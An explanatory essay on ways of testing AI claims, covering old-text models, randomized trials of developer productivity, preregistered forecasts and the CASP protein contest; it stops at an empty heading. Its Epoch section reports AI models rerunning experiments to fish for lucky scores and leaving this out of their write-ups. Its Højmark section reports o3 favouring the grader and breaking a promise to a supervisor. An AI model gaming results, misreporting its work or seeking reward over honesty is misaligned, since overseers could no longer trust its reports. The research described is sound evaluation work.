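Finnveden writes that, ideally, someone would train a competent model on no data from the last 3 years, or 30, or possibly 300. The first obstacle is dating the text, because web pages change after publication. An article dated 2019 may include a correction from 2021. Some researchers have avoided this problem by using only a few websites with trustworthy dates, which excludes most of the web. Dating a page too early is more harmful than dating it too late, because it can expose the model to events after the cutoff rather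 than just deprive it of a little material.

Developers could also train a model on text in chronological order and save copies along the way, which would give them a series of models with successive cutoffs from a single run. Finnveden did not know whether this would make the models less capable, and recommended small trials because a company must choose the order before starting an expensive run. Very early cutoffs are also a problem because there is so little old text that developers would need to add artificial text, written by models that know about the present.

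Even a perfect test on past events could draw on only one history. A model with a 1930 training cutoff can answer thousands of questions about the next 30 years, but many of the answers depend on whether there was a second world war. A method of reasoning that happened to predict the war correctly would look excellent on all of those questions.

### Models trained only on old text

When Finnveden wrote in 2024, such models were mostly an aspiration, but several research groups released them in 2025 and 2026. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of chat models, each trained only on data from before a fixed date. The researchers describe the models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound, because it reflects only what the models could predict without having seen the future.

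Other developers went back much further. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text, all from before 1931. The project's model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a modern counterpart with the same design and amount of training computation, so that researchers can compare the two.

Developers have to check that a model's training data contains nothing from after its cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested a model called TypewriterLM with a question about each of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event before 1913 suggests that the model has learned the history of its period, while a correct answer about a later event suggests that its training data includes modern text. The paper also measured surprise, meaning how improbable the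 model rated the wording of a description of each event. For TypewriterLM and similar models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and was higher overall afterwards.

Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on talkie, with nearly 5,000 event descriptions from *The New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Surprise is only a rough measure of how foresight fades with time, because it also depends on vocabulary. For a model trained only on text up to 1930, surprise would be high for a sentence about astronauts and television even if the model had predicted space travel.

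Talkie's explicit forecasts were often wrong. It treated a second world war as unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. These errors reveal little about the model's skill, because plenty of people in 1930 also expected peace. A fair test would compare talkie's probabilities with those of people at the time over many questions.

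A model that knows less is also less capable. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent the past. When the researchers measured which answers each model rated most probable, talkie came first in every category, partly because modern models rate modern phrasing as more probable. But when the models had to write their answers, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. A poor forecast from talkie may therefore result more from its limited ability than from the event being hard to predict.

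On narrower tasks, training a model on older text can reduce its performance only slightly. The model Vatsal used on earnings calls, initially trained on text from 1976 to 1995, forecast as well as versions initially trained on modern financial and web text. Levine and colleagues also gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. At least one model wrote a correct program. It could not have memorised the solution, so this is better evidence of generalisation than the same success by a modern model.

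Researchers have also used older ordinary models. *FOReCAst* (2025) included GPT-2, whose training data end in December 2017, and found that models were not clearly better on questions close to their cutoffs than on later ones. The researchers conclude that forecasting takes more than up-to-date knowledge. GPT-2 may also have been too weak at forecasting to get much worse on later questions.

### Asking AI to rediscover an invention

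An old cutoff also lets researchers test whether a model can invent things. Levine and colleagues suggest asking whether a model trained on text up to 1930 could come up with the helicopter design that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

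*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a more modest test of this kind, which Epoch AI reported in October 2026. The test was based on a recent invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which an AI model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had finished training without seeing the paper that introduced SDPO. Epoch asked each model to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The models had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

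Epoch measured success as a share of the improvement made by SDPO, the human method. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain. Sol's method achieved 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar running times and left out improvements that broke the task's rules, and even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

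Both models had reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average even when the method does nothing. The models' working notes showed that they understood this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch could correct the scores only because its researchers checked the work behind them.

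While Epoch was preparing its results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch could no longer use these models to test whether an AI would have invented the method, but it could test whether knowing the method was enough to reproduce the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result, so some of the difficulty was in carrying out the idea rather than thinking of it.

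Epoch tested the models against only one invention, SDPO. The comparison was demanding because SDPO had worked, whereas many human attempts to improve AI training presumably fail. The models fell well short of this one successful project, but the test did not measure how they compare with a typical researcher given the same 3,000 hours. Owen and Bye say Epoch plans to expand and repeat the test.

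*ResearchGym* (2026) used a similar design with five tasks from papers published in 2025, withholding each paper's main method. An agent built on GPT-5 beat the existing methods it was given in only 1 of 15 runs. Each run lasted up to 24 hours on a single processor, far less than Epoch allowed.

The instructions in such a test can reveal part of the answer. The AI company Prime Intellect asks agents to train a small language model to a set standard in fewer than the 3,290 steps that a well-tuned existing method needs. People have claimed to do it in 2,600. The agents know from the start that a better method exists, but the first people to look for one could not be sure.

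A test based on a published paper also stops working once new models have trained on the paper, as happened to Epoch within months. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by using unpublished research. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' own authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They knew the questions better than anyone, but they were also judging a rival to their own work.

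## The case for controlled experiments

Many claims about AI say that an outcome is better than it would have been without the AI. Records of past events can be used to check a system's answers, but they don't show what would have happened without it. A company that adopts a coding assistant can look up how long its projects took, but not how long the same projects would have taken without the assistant. Defenders of experiments argue that the only trustworthy way to estimate this is to decide at random when people get the AI.

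### What random assignment adds

Suppose the outcome is the time a programming task takes. Each task i has two possible times, Yᵢ(1) with AI and Yᵢ(0) without it. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between them over all N tasks:

Average treatment effect = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

A developer who has solved a problem cannot solve it again as a newcomer, so nobody can observe how long that developer takes on the same task both with and without the AI system. Every study therefore has to estimate the missing time from other evidence.

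A before-and-after comparison uses past task times as its baseline. Suppose a developer's typical task took 100 minutes last year and takes 90 minutes now with AI, so the AI seems to save 10 minutes. If the developer has since learned the project well enough to finish in 80 minutes without AI, the AI actually adds 10 minutes.

Comparing tasks done with and without AI in the same month avoids that problem, but developers choose when to use AI, which creates another. Suppose half the tasks are short and half are long, and AI makes every task take 10% longer, so short tasks take 66 minutes instead of 60 and long ones take 330 instead of 300.

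| Who decides when to use AI | Average time with AI | Average time without AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, who use it only for short tasks | 66 minutes | 300 minutes | 78% less time |
| A coin toss | 198 minutes | 180 minutes | 10% more time |

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where early adopters of AI had been submitting nearly two standard deviations more work than their colleagues even before they adopted it. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would have credited the AI with that difference.

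A coin toss works because it has nothing to do with how hard a task is, who does it or when. The two groups of tasks are therefore alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. One group may still get harder tasks by chance, but this error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and the confidence interval allows for it. Medical researchers test drugs the same way.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

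METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind on AI and software work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects that averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average.

Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether to allow AI for each task. When METR allowed AI, the developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, put the finished work through the project's normal review, and reported how long each task took, including revisions.

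METR expressed the effect as a ratio rather than a difference in minutes:

Change in time = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative result means that AI saved time.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time from allowing AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
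| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers expected AI to make them faster, and after months of working with it they still believed it had, when it had actually slowed them down. Their final estimate of its effect was wrong by 39 percentage points. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference AI made. They had never seen that difference directly, since each of them did each task only once.

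Feedback from one's own work is thus a poor guide to what AI changes, but most people rely on it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of such tools, notes that self-reports are the most common evidence on developers' productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found that opinion-based results were largely positive, while many more of the objective and statistically tested results were neutral or negative.

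The evidence for the slowdown has weaknesses too. The confidence interval only just excludes zero, and 16 people are a small sample. The AI group also got slightly harder tasks by chance, and the raw 34% increase in time fell to 19% after METR adjusted for the developers' own forecasts of difficulty. The developers timed themselves and knew when they were using AI, but they believed it made them faster, so any bias towards that belief should have made the slowdown look smaller.

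Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large and complex code. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. The sample was too small to test each explanation properly, so all five are tentative.

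Several of the five would not apply to a beginner, a new project or a better model. The 19% figure comes from experienced developers working on familiar code with tools that are now well over a year old, so it is weak evidence of how much time today's agents save.

### Why other trials found gains

Earlier experiments mostly found that AI helped. Becker and colleagues cite two, in which developers finished 56% and 21% faster with AI. The 56% speedup came from writing a basic web server, a self-contained exercise that probably resembled many examples in the AI's training data. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, with larger gains among less experienced developers.

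These results can all be correct, because the trials used different people, tasks and measures. But the number of finished tasks can rise when developers split their work into smaller pieces, and the number of lines can rise when the AI writes longer code. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. Measuring productivity in lines of code would have shown a large gain, even though the tasks took longer. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before the coin toss and then measuring the time it took.

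### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that allowing AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR was mainly worried about which developers and tasks had dropped out of the trial.

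In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), METR reports that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they were not submitting some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

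Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts that time by 10% on half of them and by 50% on the other half. The average saving is 30%. If the developer submits only the tasks with the smaller saving, even a flawless experiment will measure a saving of 10%.

Dropping tasks after the coin toss is worse, because the two groups of tasks are no longer alike. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Timekeeping also became unreliable, since developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

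METR concluded that the data did not reliably show the current effect and that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. That is plausible, but how much larger is unknown. People may refuse to work without AI because they would be slower or because they would enjoy the work less, so their refusal doesn't prove that AI saves time. In the 2025 trial, developers tended to keep using Cursor even though AI was slowing them down, and some said the work took less effort with AI.

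### Estimates without a control group

METR has since tried several substitutes. In one, it analyzed 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with the coding agent Claude Code to estimate an upper bound on the time saved. In another, a survey published in May 2026, it asked 349 technical workers separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth because of AI). For example, someone who uses AI to build an elaborate chart that nobody needs gains a lot of speed but very little value.

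The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed and a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in AI.

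Respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way. The trial's participants did different work, so the trial doesn't show that the respondents were wrong, but the survey couldn't test whether they were.

Another substitute is to work backwards from output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a standard economic model, if researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding and now produce M times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that factor is 2.8. It would be 2.3 with β = 0.4 and 3.5 with β = 0.6.

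The model assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. METR's 2025 trial gave a reason to doubt this, because developers' finished work contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the estimated gain to about 2.1. Kwa thinks the true figure is probably above 2, but the estimate depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured at Anthropic.

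METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main estimate, summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even complete access to a company's records does not remove this ambiguity, because faster progress can have several causes at once.

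The strongest non-experimental studies compare changes rather than levels. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues have accepted). They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a developer's output after starting to use AI and subtracts the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If an adopter goes from 10 pull requests a month to 13 while the others go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect is two pull requests a month.

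By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between developers and for trends that affect everyone. It fails if developers tend to start using AI just as they begin a busy project, since their output would have risen anyway. The researchers regard their results as strong evidence that AI raised output, but say they cannot determine the exact size of the effect without random assignment.

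The number of pull requests each reviewer handled also doubled, and a larger share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a related problem in data from 718 firms. AI increased coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output, and for AI agents the bottleneck was code review. Even a perfectly randomised trial would miss this if it timed only the coding.

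### Experiments on the system itself

Experimenters can copy an AI model and put one copy in each condition, which they cannot do with a person. This lets them compare outcomes for the same subject. The model's answers may vary randomly, but experimenters can average out that variation over many runs. They can therefore test why a system succeeds as well as whether it does.

The simplest controlled experiment changes one input and keeps the rest fixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. A tester could expose such a shortcut by editing the hospital's markings on an image while leaving the lungs untouched. If the diagnosis changes, the detector was relying on the markings.

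Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the same idea to a model's beliefs. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. While the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make a model believe that the grader rewarded something different from what the developers wanted.

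Telling the model so in its instructions did not work well, because models sometimes recognised the conflict as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. The researchers instead trained copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones. Another learned the reverse. The measure was the difference between the two copies:

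Gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them and users do not) − (rate of single quotes when users prefer them and the grader does not)

If the first copy used single quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. In the main analysis, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, which keeps results comparable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

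An earlier version of the experiment failed because it changed only one preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European Union law favoured a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it adopted the style, which made it look as if it cared about the law itself. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

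A test like this could produce convincing but meaningless numbers. To check, the researchers ran it on models with known traits. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority every time. With the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 points.

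On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training rather than the test, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training had moved it towards users. That is plausible, but it means the evidence better supports using the test to detect changes between versions of a model than using it to decide whom a single version obeys.

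In the main experiment, the researchers looked for such a change by testing four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average, though the trend was weak or uncertain on some sets. There was little change in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. If later versions had merely become better at absorbing the documents, the gaps in these conflicts should have grown too.

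In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
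|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early version broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. Comparing a trained copy with the original would have mixed that effect with the effect of the belief. Comparing two copies that were both trained on text about honesty largely avoids this.

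The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. Nobody could have learned this by counting how often it kept its promises. The result applies to unreleased versions of o3 on coding tasks, and the researchers limit their claims to the situations they tested.

### Cost, delay and refusal

Critics object that controlled experiments cost too much. In its first trial, METR paid about $74,000 for roughly 490 hours of work at $150 an hour, not counting the researchers' own time. The interval was 37 points wide, and halving it would take about four times as much data. METR expects such trials to become more expensive, because the extra work needed to complete a task without AI grows as AI improves.

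Delay is harder to fix with money. METR collected data for its first trial until June 2025 and announced in February 2026 that its second trial had become unreliable. By then, agents that carry out whole tasks had replaced much of the chat and editing assistance METR had originally tested. Delay affects experiments on copies of a model less, because they need no volunteers and testers can repeat them on each new version.

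The most serious objection to trials with people may be that participants refuse to work without AI. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a LessWrong essay, calls METR's first trial the best evidence available on developers' productivity, but doubts that anyone will repeat it now that AI use is so widespread. Another LessWrong essay, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests dropping the control group. Experts would estimate how long a task takes without AI, perhaps 80 hours for a simple program that runs JavaScript code, and the tester would time a person doing it with AI. This is cheap and nobody has to give up AI, but any error in the experts' estimate becomes an error in the result.

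Other designs keep random assignment and make it easier to accept. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would prevent developers from withholding particular tasks but would deter even more of them from joining. A company introducing a new tool could draw lots for who gets it first. Those still waiting would serve as the control group, and everyone would eventually get the tool.

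METR's survey report suggests another approach, which is to ask people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI for a month and then take it away from some of them. If the experimenters chose at random who would lose access and paid those people the prices they had named, the heaviest users could take part too. The survey's median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, so this would be expensive.

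METR's pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 gave all the participants AI and the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks on which AI helped most. Those with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as those with Opus 4.6, an older model, but the pilot didn't measure the speedup over working without AI.

A series of such trials could track progress from one model to the next. If people worked 1.5 times as fast with a later model as with Fable 5 on the same kind of task, they would work about 2.7 times as fast as with Opus 4.6. Comparing these models with working without AI would still require testing one of them against unaided people, and that test becomes harder to run as fewer people are willing to work unaided.

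## The case for predictions fixed before the outcome

Testing a forecast requires no volunteers or control group. Someone writes down the system's forecast, waits, and compares it with what happens. Defenders of this method think it deserves more trust than other methods because nobody knows the answer when the system makes its forecast. The answer cannot leak into the system, and the developer cannot adjust the system to match it.

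A live forecast can also expose errors that a test on old data would miss. Denning (2025), in *Forecasting*, describes the models engineers use to calculate how much work a network of computers can handle. Given measured workloads, these models are accurate to within 5%. For a network that nobody has built yet, the engineers have to guess the workload, and they can't find out how much error the guess added until they run the network and measure it. A test that uses measured workloads leaves that error out.

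### Recording and scoring a prediction

Before anyone submits a forecast, the test organiser publishes the questions, the rule for deciding each outcome, the scoring formula and the deadline. Entrants state which version of their system they are using and answer every question. A third party timestamps and stores each forecast. After the deadline, nobody can edit or withdraw a forecast, and the organiser scores the whole set. The rules also cover missing answers, which might count as forecasts of 50%.

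Suppose a system gives each of 100 events an 80% chance, and 60 of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If the developer quietly withdraws half of the 40 forecasts for events that didn't happen, the score improves to 0.19 and the system appears to have skill.

Entering many times has the same effect. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, which looks remarkable only to someone who doesn't know about the other 1,023 people.

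Some forecasters need secrecy, for example because their forecasts would move a market. They can publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. When they later release the file, anyone can check that it matches the code, which proves that the forecasts existed when the code was published. A forecaster could still publish codes for a hundred different files and release only the most accurate one, so the organiser needs a register of everything each entrant submitted.

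### Does a predicted fact count for more than a fitted one?

Philosophers use the term "accommodation" for building a theory to fit known facts. They have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a successful prediction supports a theory more strongly than accommodation does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar".

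Patrick Maher's 1988 thought experiment supports Whewell's side. One person watches 99 coin tosses, which come out in no apparent order, then recites the results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first toss, including heads on the last, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both now hold the same theory and have the same evidence for it, but most people would trust only the second person about the last toss.

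Maher's explanation is that the successful predictions are evidence of a reliable method. Suppose one person in a thousand has a perfect way of predicting tosses and everyone else guesses. After ten correct predictions, the probability that a given person has the method is:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 51%

If we start by giving someone a 0.1% chance of being able to predict coin tosses, 99 correct predictions raise that chance to practically 100%. It stays at 0.1% if they only recite tosses they have already seen, since anyone could do that.

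The philosopher Marc Lange changed Maher's case so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The person who watched them then seems about as trustworthy on the next toss as the person who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern and it matters much less who spotted it first. Maher's case depends on the order looking random, which leaves the predictor's success as the only sign that something connects the tosses.

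Peter Lipton defended prediction for a different reason. People who know the result they have to explain may fudge, forcing their theory to fit it. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, supporters of phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, proposed that it had negative weight. Other scientists could in principle notice a fudge by examining the theory, but scientists are imperfect judges of this, particularly in their own theories, so it helps to know that a theorist didn't know the result beforehand.

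John Worrall accepts that predictions often count for more but denies that timing is the reason. He says a theory has a core and some adjustable values. For example, physicists calculated the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern of light and dark bands produced by a sodium lamp. The wave theory with that wavelength then fitted the bands, but this gave little support to its core, the idea that light is a wave, because the physicists had chosen the wavelength to fit them. If the theory with the same wavelength correctly predicts the result of another experiment, that success supports the core too. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that Maher's account does not show that the order of theory and evidence matters in any scientifically significant way.

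Worrall's distinction applies to AI products. A vendor might set a scanner's alarm threshold so that the scanner catches 90% of the tumours in a hospital's old images. The vendor can't then use the 90% as evidence that the scanner works, because flagging 90% of patients at random would also catch about 90% of the tumours.

Some claims fitted to existing data are still very well supported. Deborah Mayo gives the example of a class's average test score, which a teacher calculates from the scores themselves. This method ensures that the claimed average fits the scores, but a false average would not fit them. Likewise, the claim "the system got 910 of these 1,000 cases right" needs no prediction to support it. Prediction becomes important when someone claims that the system will do as well on the next 1,000 cases.

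### Overfitting

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) explained the advantage of prediction statistically. Data contain random variation as well as real patterns. Someone who fits a theory too closely to the data builds the random variation into the theory, which statisticians call overfitting.

Suppose the underlying trend in a shop's monthly sales is a rise of 1,000 every month, with random ups and downs of about 500. One analyst fits a straight line to five months of data. Another fits a fourth-degree polynomial, a more flexible formula whose curve passes through every point.

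| Month | Actual sales | Straight line | Curve through every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| 6 (forecast) | about 6 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

The curve fits the first five months exactly, but its forecast for the sixth is more than three times too high. Anyone who compared the two methods only on past months would wrongly choose the curve.

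Hitchcock and Sober used a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that estimates how well a model will predict new data:

Score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable values, so the formula penalizes flexible models. The line has two adjustable values and the curve has five. If the random variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the line scores −4.4 and the curve −5, leaving out a constant shared by both. The line scores only slightly better because the formula estimates accuracy on new data from the same five months and doesn't account for how wildly the curve behaves beyond them.

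Hitchcock and Sober then imagined two scientists with the same data. Penny proposed a theory after seeing part of the data and accurately predicted the rest, while Annie saw all of it before proposing hers. If an observer can calculate Akaike's score for both theories, it makes no difference who predicted what. If the observer doesn't know the theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is a reason to think that she didn't overfit and that her theory will predict better than Annie's.

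A buyer of an AI system is usually in the same position as that observer, because the developer rarely reveals how many versions it tried before choosing one. Even full disclosure might not show whether the system is overfitted, because the number of adjustable values is a poor guide to overfitting in large neural networks. These networks often predict well with far more adjustable values than Akaike's formula would seem to allow. The buyer learns more by seeing how the system performs on data the developer didn't use to build it.

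### When the system could not have known

Those data don't have to come from the future. If a system provably had no access to an outcome, and nobody used the outcome to tune or select the system, a correct prediction of a past event seems to be as good as a correct forecast. Maher's argument about reliable methods, Lipton's about fudging, and Hitchcock and Sober's about overfitting all concern what went into the theory, and none requires the event to come later. In 1915, for example, Einstein explained a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for more than 50 years. The philosopher Elie Zahar counted this as a novel success for general relativity because, on his account, Einstein had not used the drift to build the theory.

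"Provably" is a demanding condition, though. Take the blind test from the section on trust, which a system passes with probability 0.9 if the claim about it is true and 0.05 if it is false. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 18. Suppose the test is a backtest with a 20% chance that the answers leaked, and that a system with leaked answers passes 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true. The probability of a pass when the claim is false rises from 0.05 to 0.22, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 4. If the chance of a leak were 1%, the ratio would be about 15. A backtest can therefore be nearly as strong as a forecast, but only if the tester can almost rule out a leak.

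The tester also has to rule out tuning. A developer who runs 50 versions on the same backtest and publishes the best one has fitted the system to those outcomes, even if no version had access to them. Outsiders can verify a public forecast from its date and the list of entries, but with a backtest they have to trust someone's account of what data the system had access to and how many times it ran.

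### Protein structures that nobody has published

Since 1994, biologists have run a contest on these principles every two years, called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular structure, which can take years to find by experiment. The organisers collect protein sequences from laboratories that have recently found the structure, or soon will, but have not published it. Entrants receive only the sequence and submit predicted structures by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing who made each prediction.

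The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one, find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the right place, and average the four percentages. Percentages of 60, 80, 95 and 100 give a score of about 84. The organisers treat a score of around 90 as comparable with experimental results.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest group, for which no similar structures were known. According to DeepMind's 2021 paper in *Nature*, AlphaFold 2's median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

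AlphaFold's results were so good that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated, *Science* reported at the time. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, had spent about ten years trying to work out the structure of a protein from a microbe, but his laboratory couldn't interpret its X-ray data. With AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, the researchers solved the structure in about half an hour. Nobody knew the structure when AlphaFold predicted it, so the answer could not have leaked.

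Later rounds showed the limits of this success. DeepMind did not enter in 2022, but many of the leading groups built on AlphaFold, and the score for modelling contacts between proteins in a complex nearly doubled. The same round introduced RNA targets, and the groups that predicted them best did not rely on deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold. In 2024 the assessors found that entrants had missed none of the folds of individual protein domains, the compact units that make up a protein. RNA predictions were still poor unless a similar structure was already available.

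CASP is therefore very strong evidence that AI can predict the shapes of single protein domains, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the shape of any biological molecule. Its targets are also limited to molecules whose structure a laboratory can determine, so it provides little evidence about proteins that have no stable shape.

### The 2026 hurricane season

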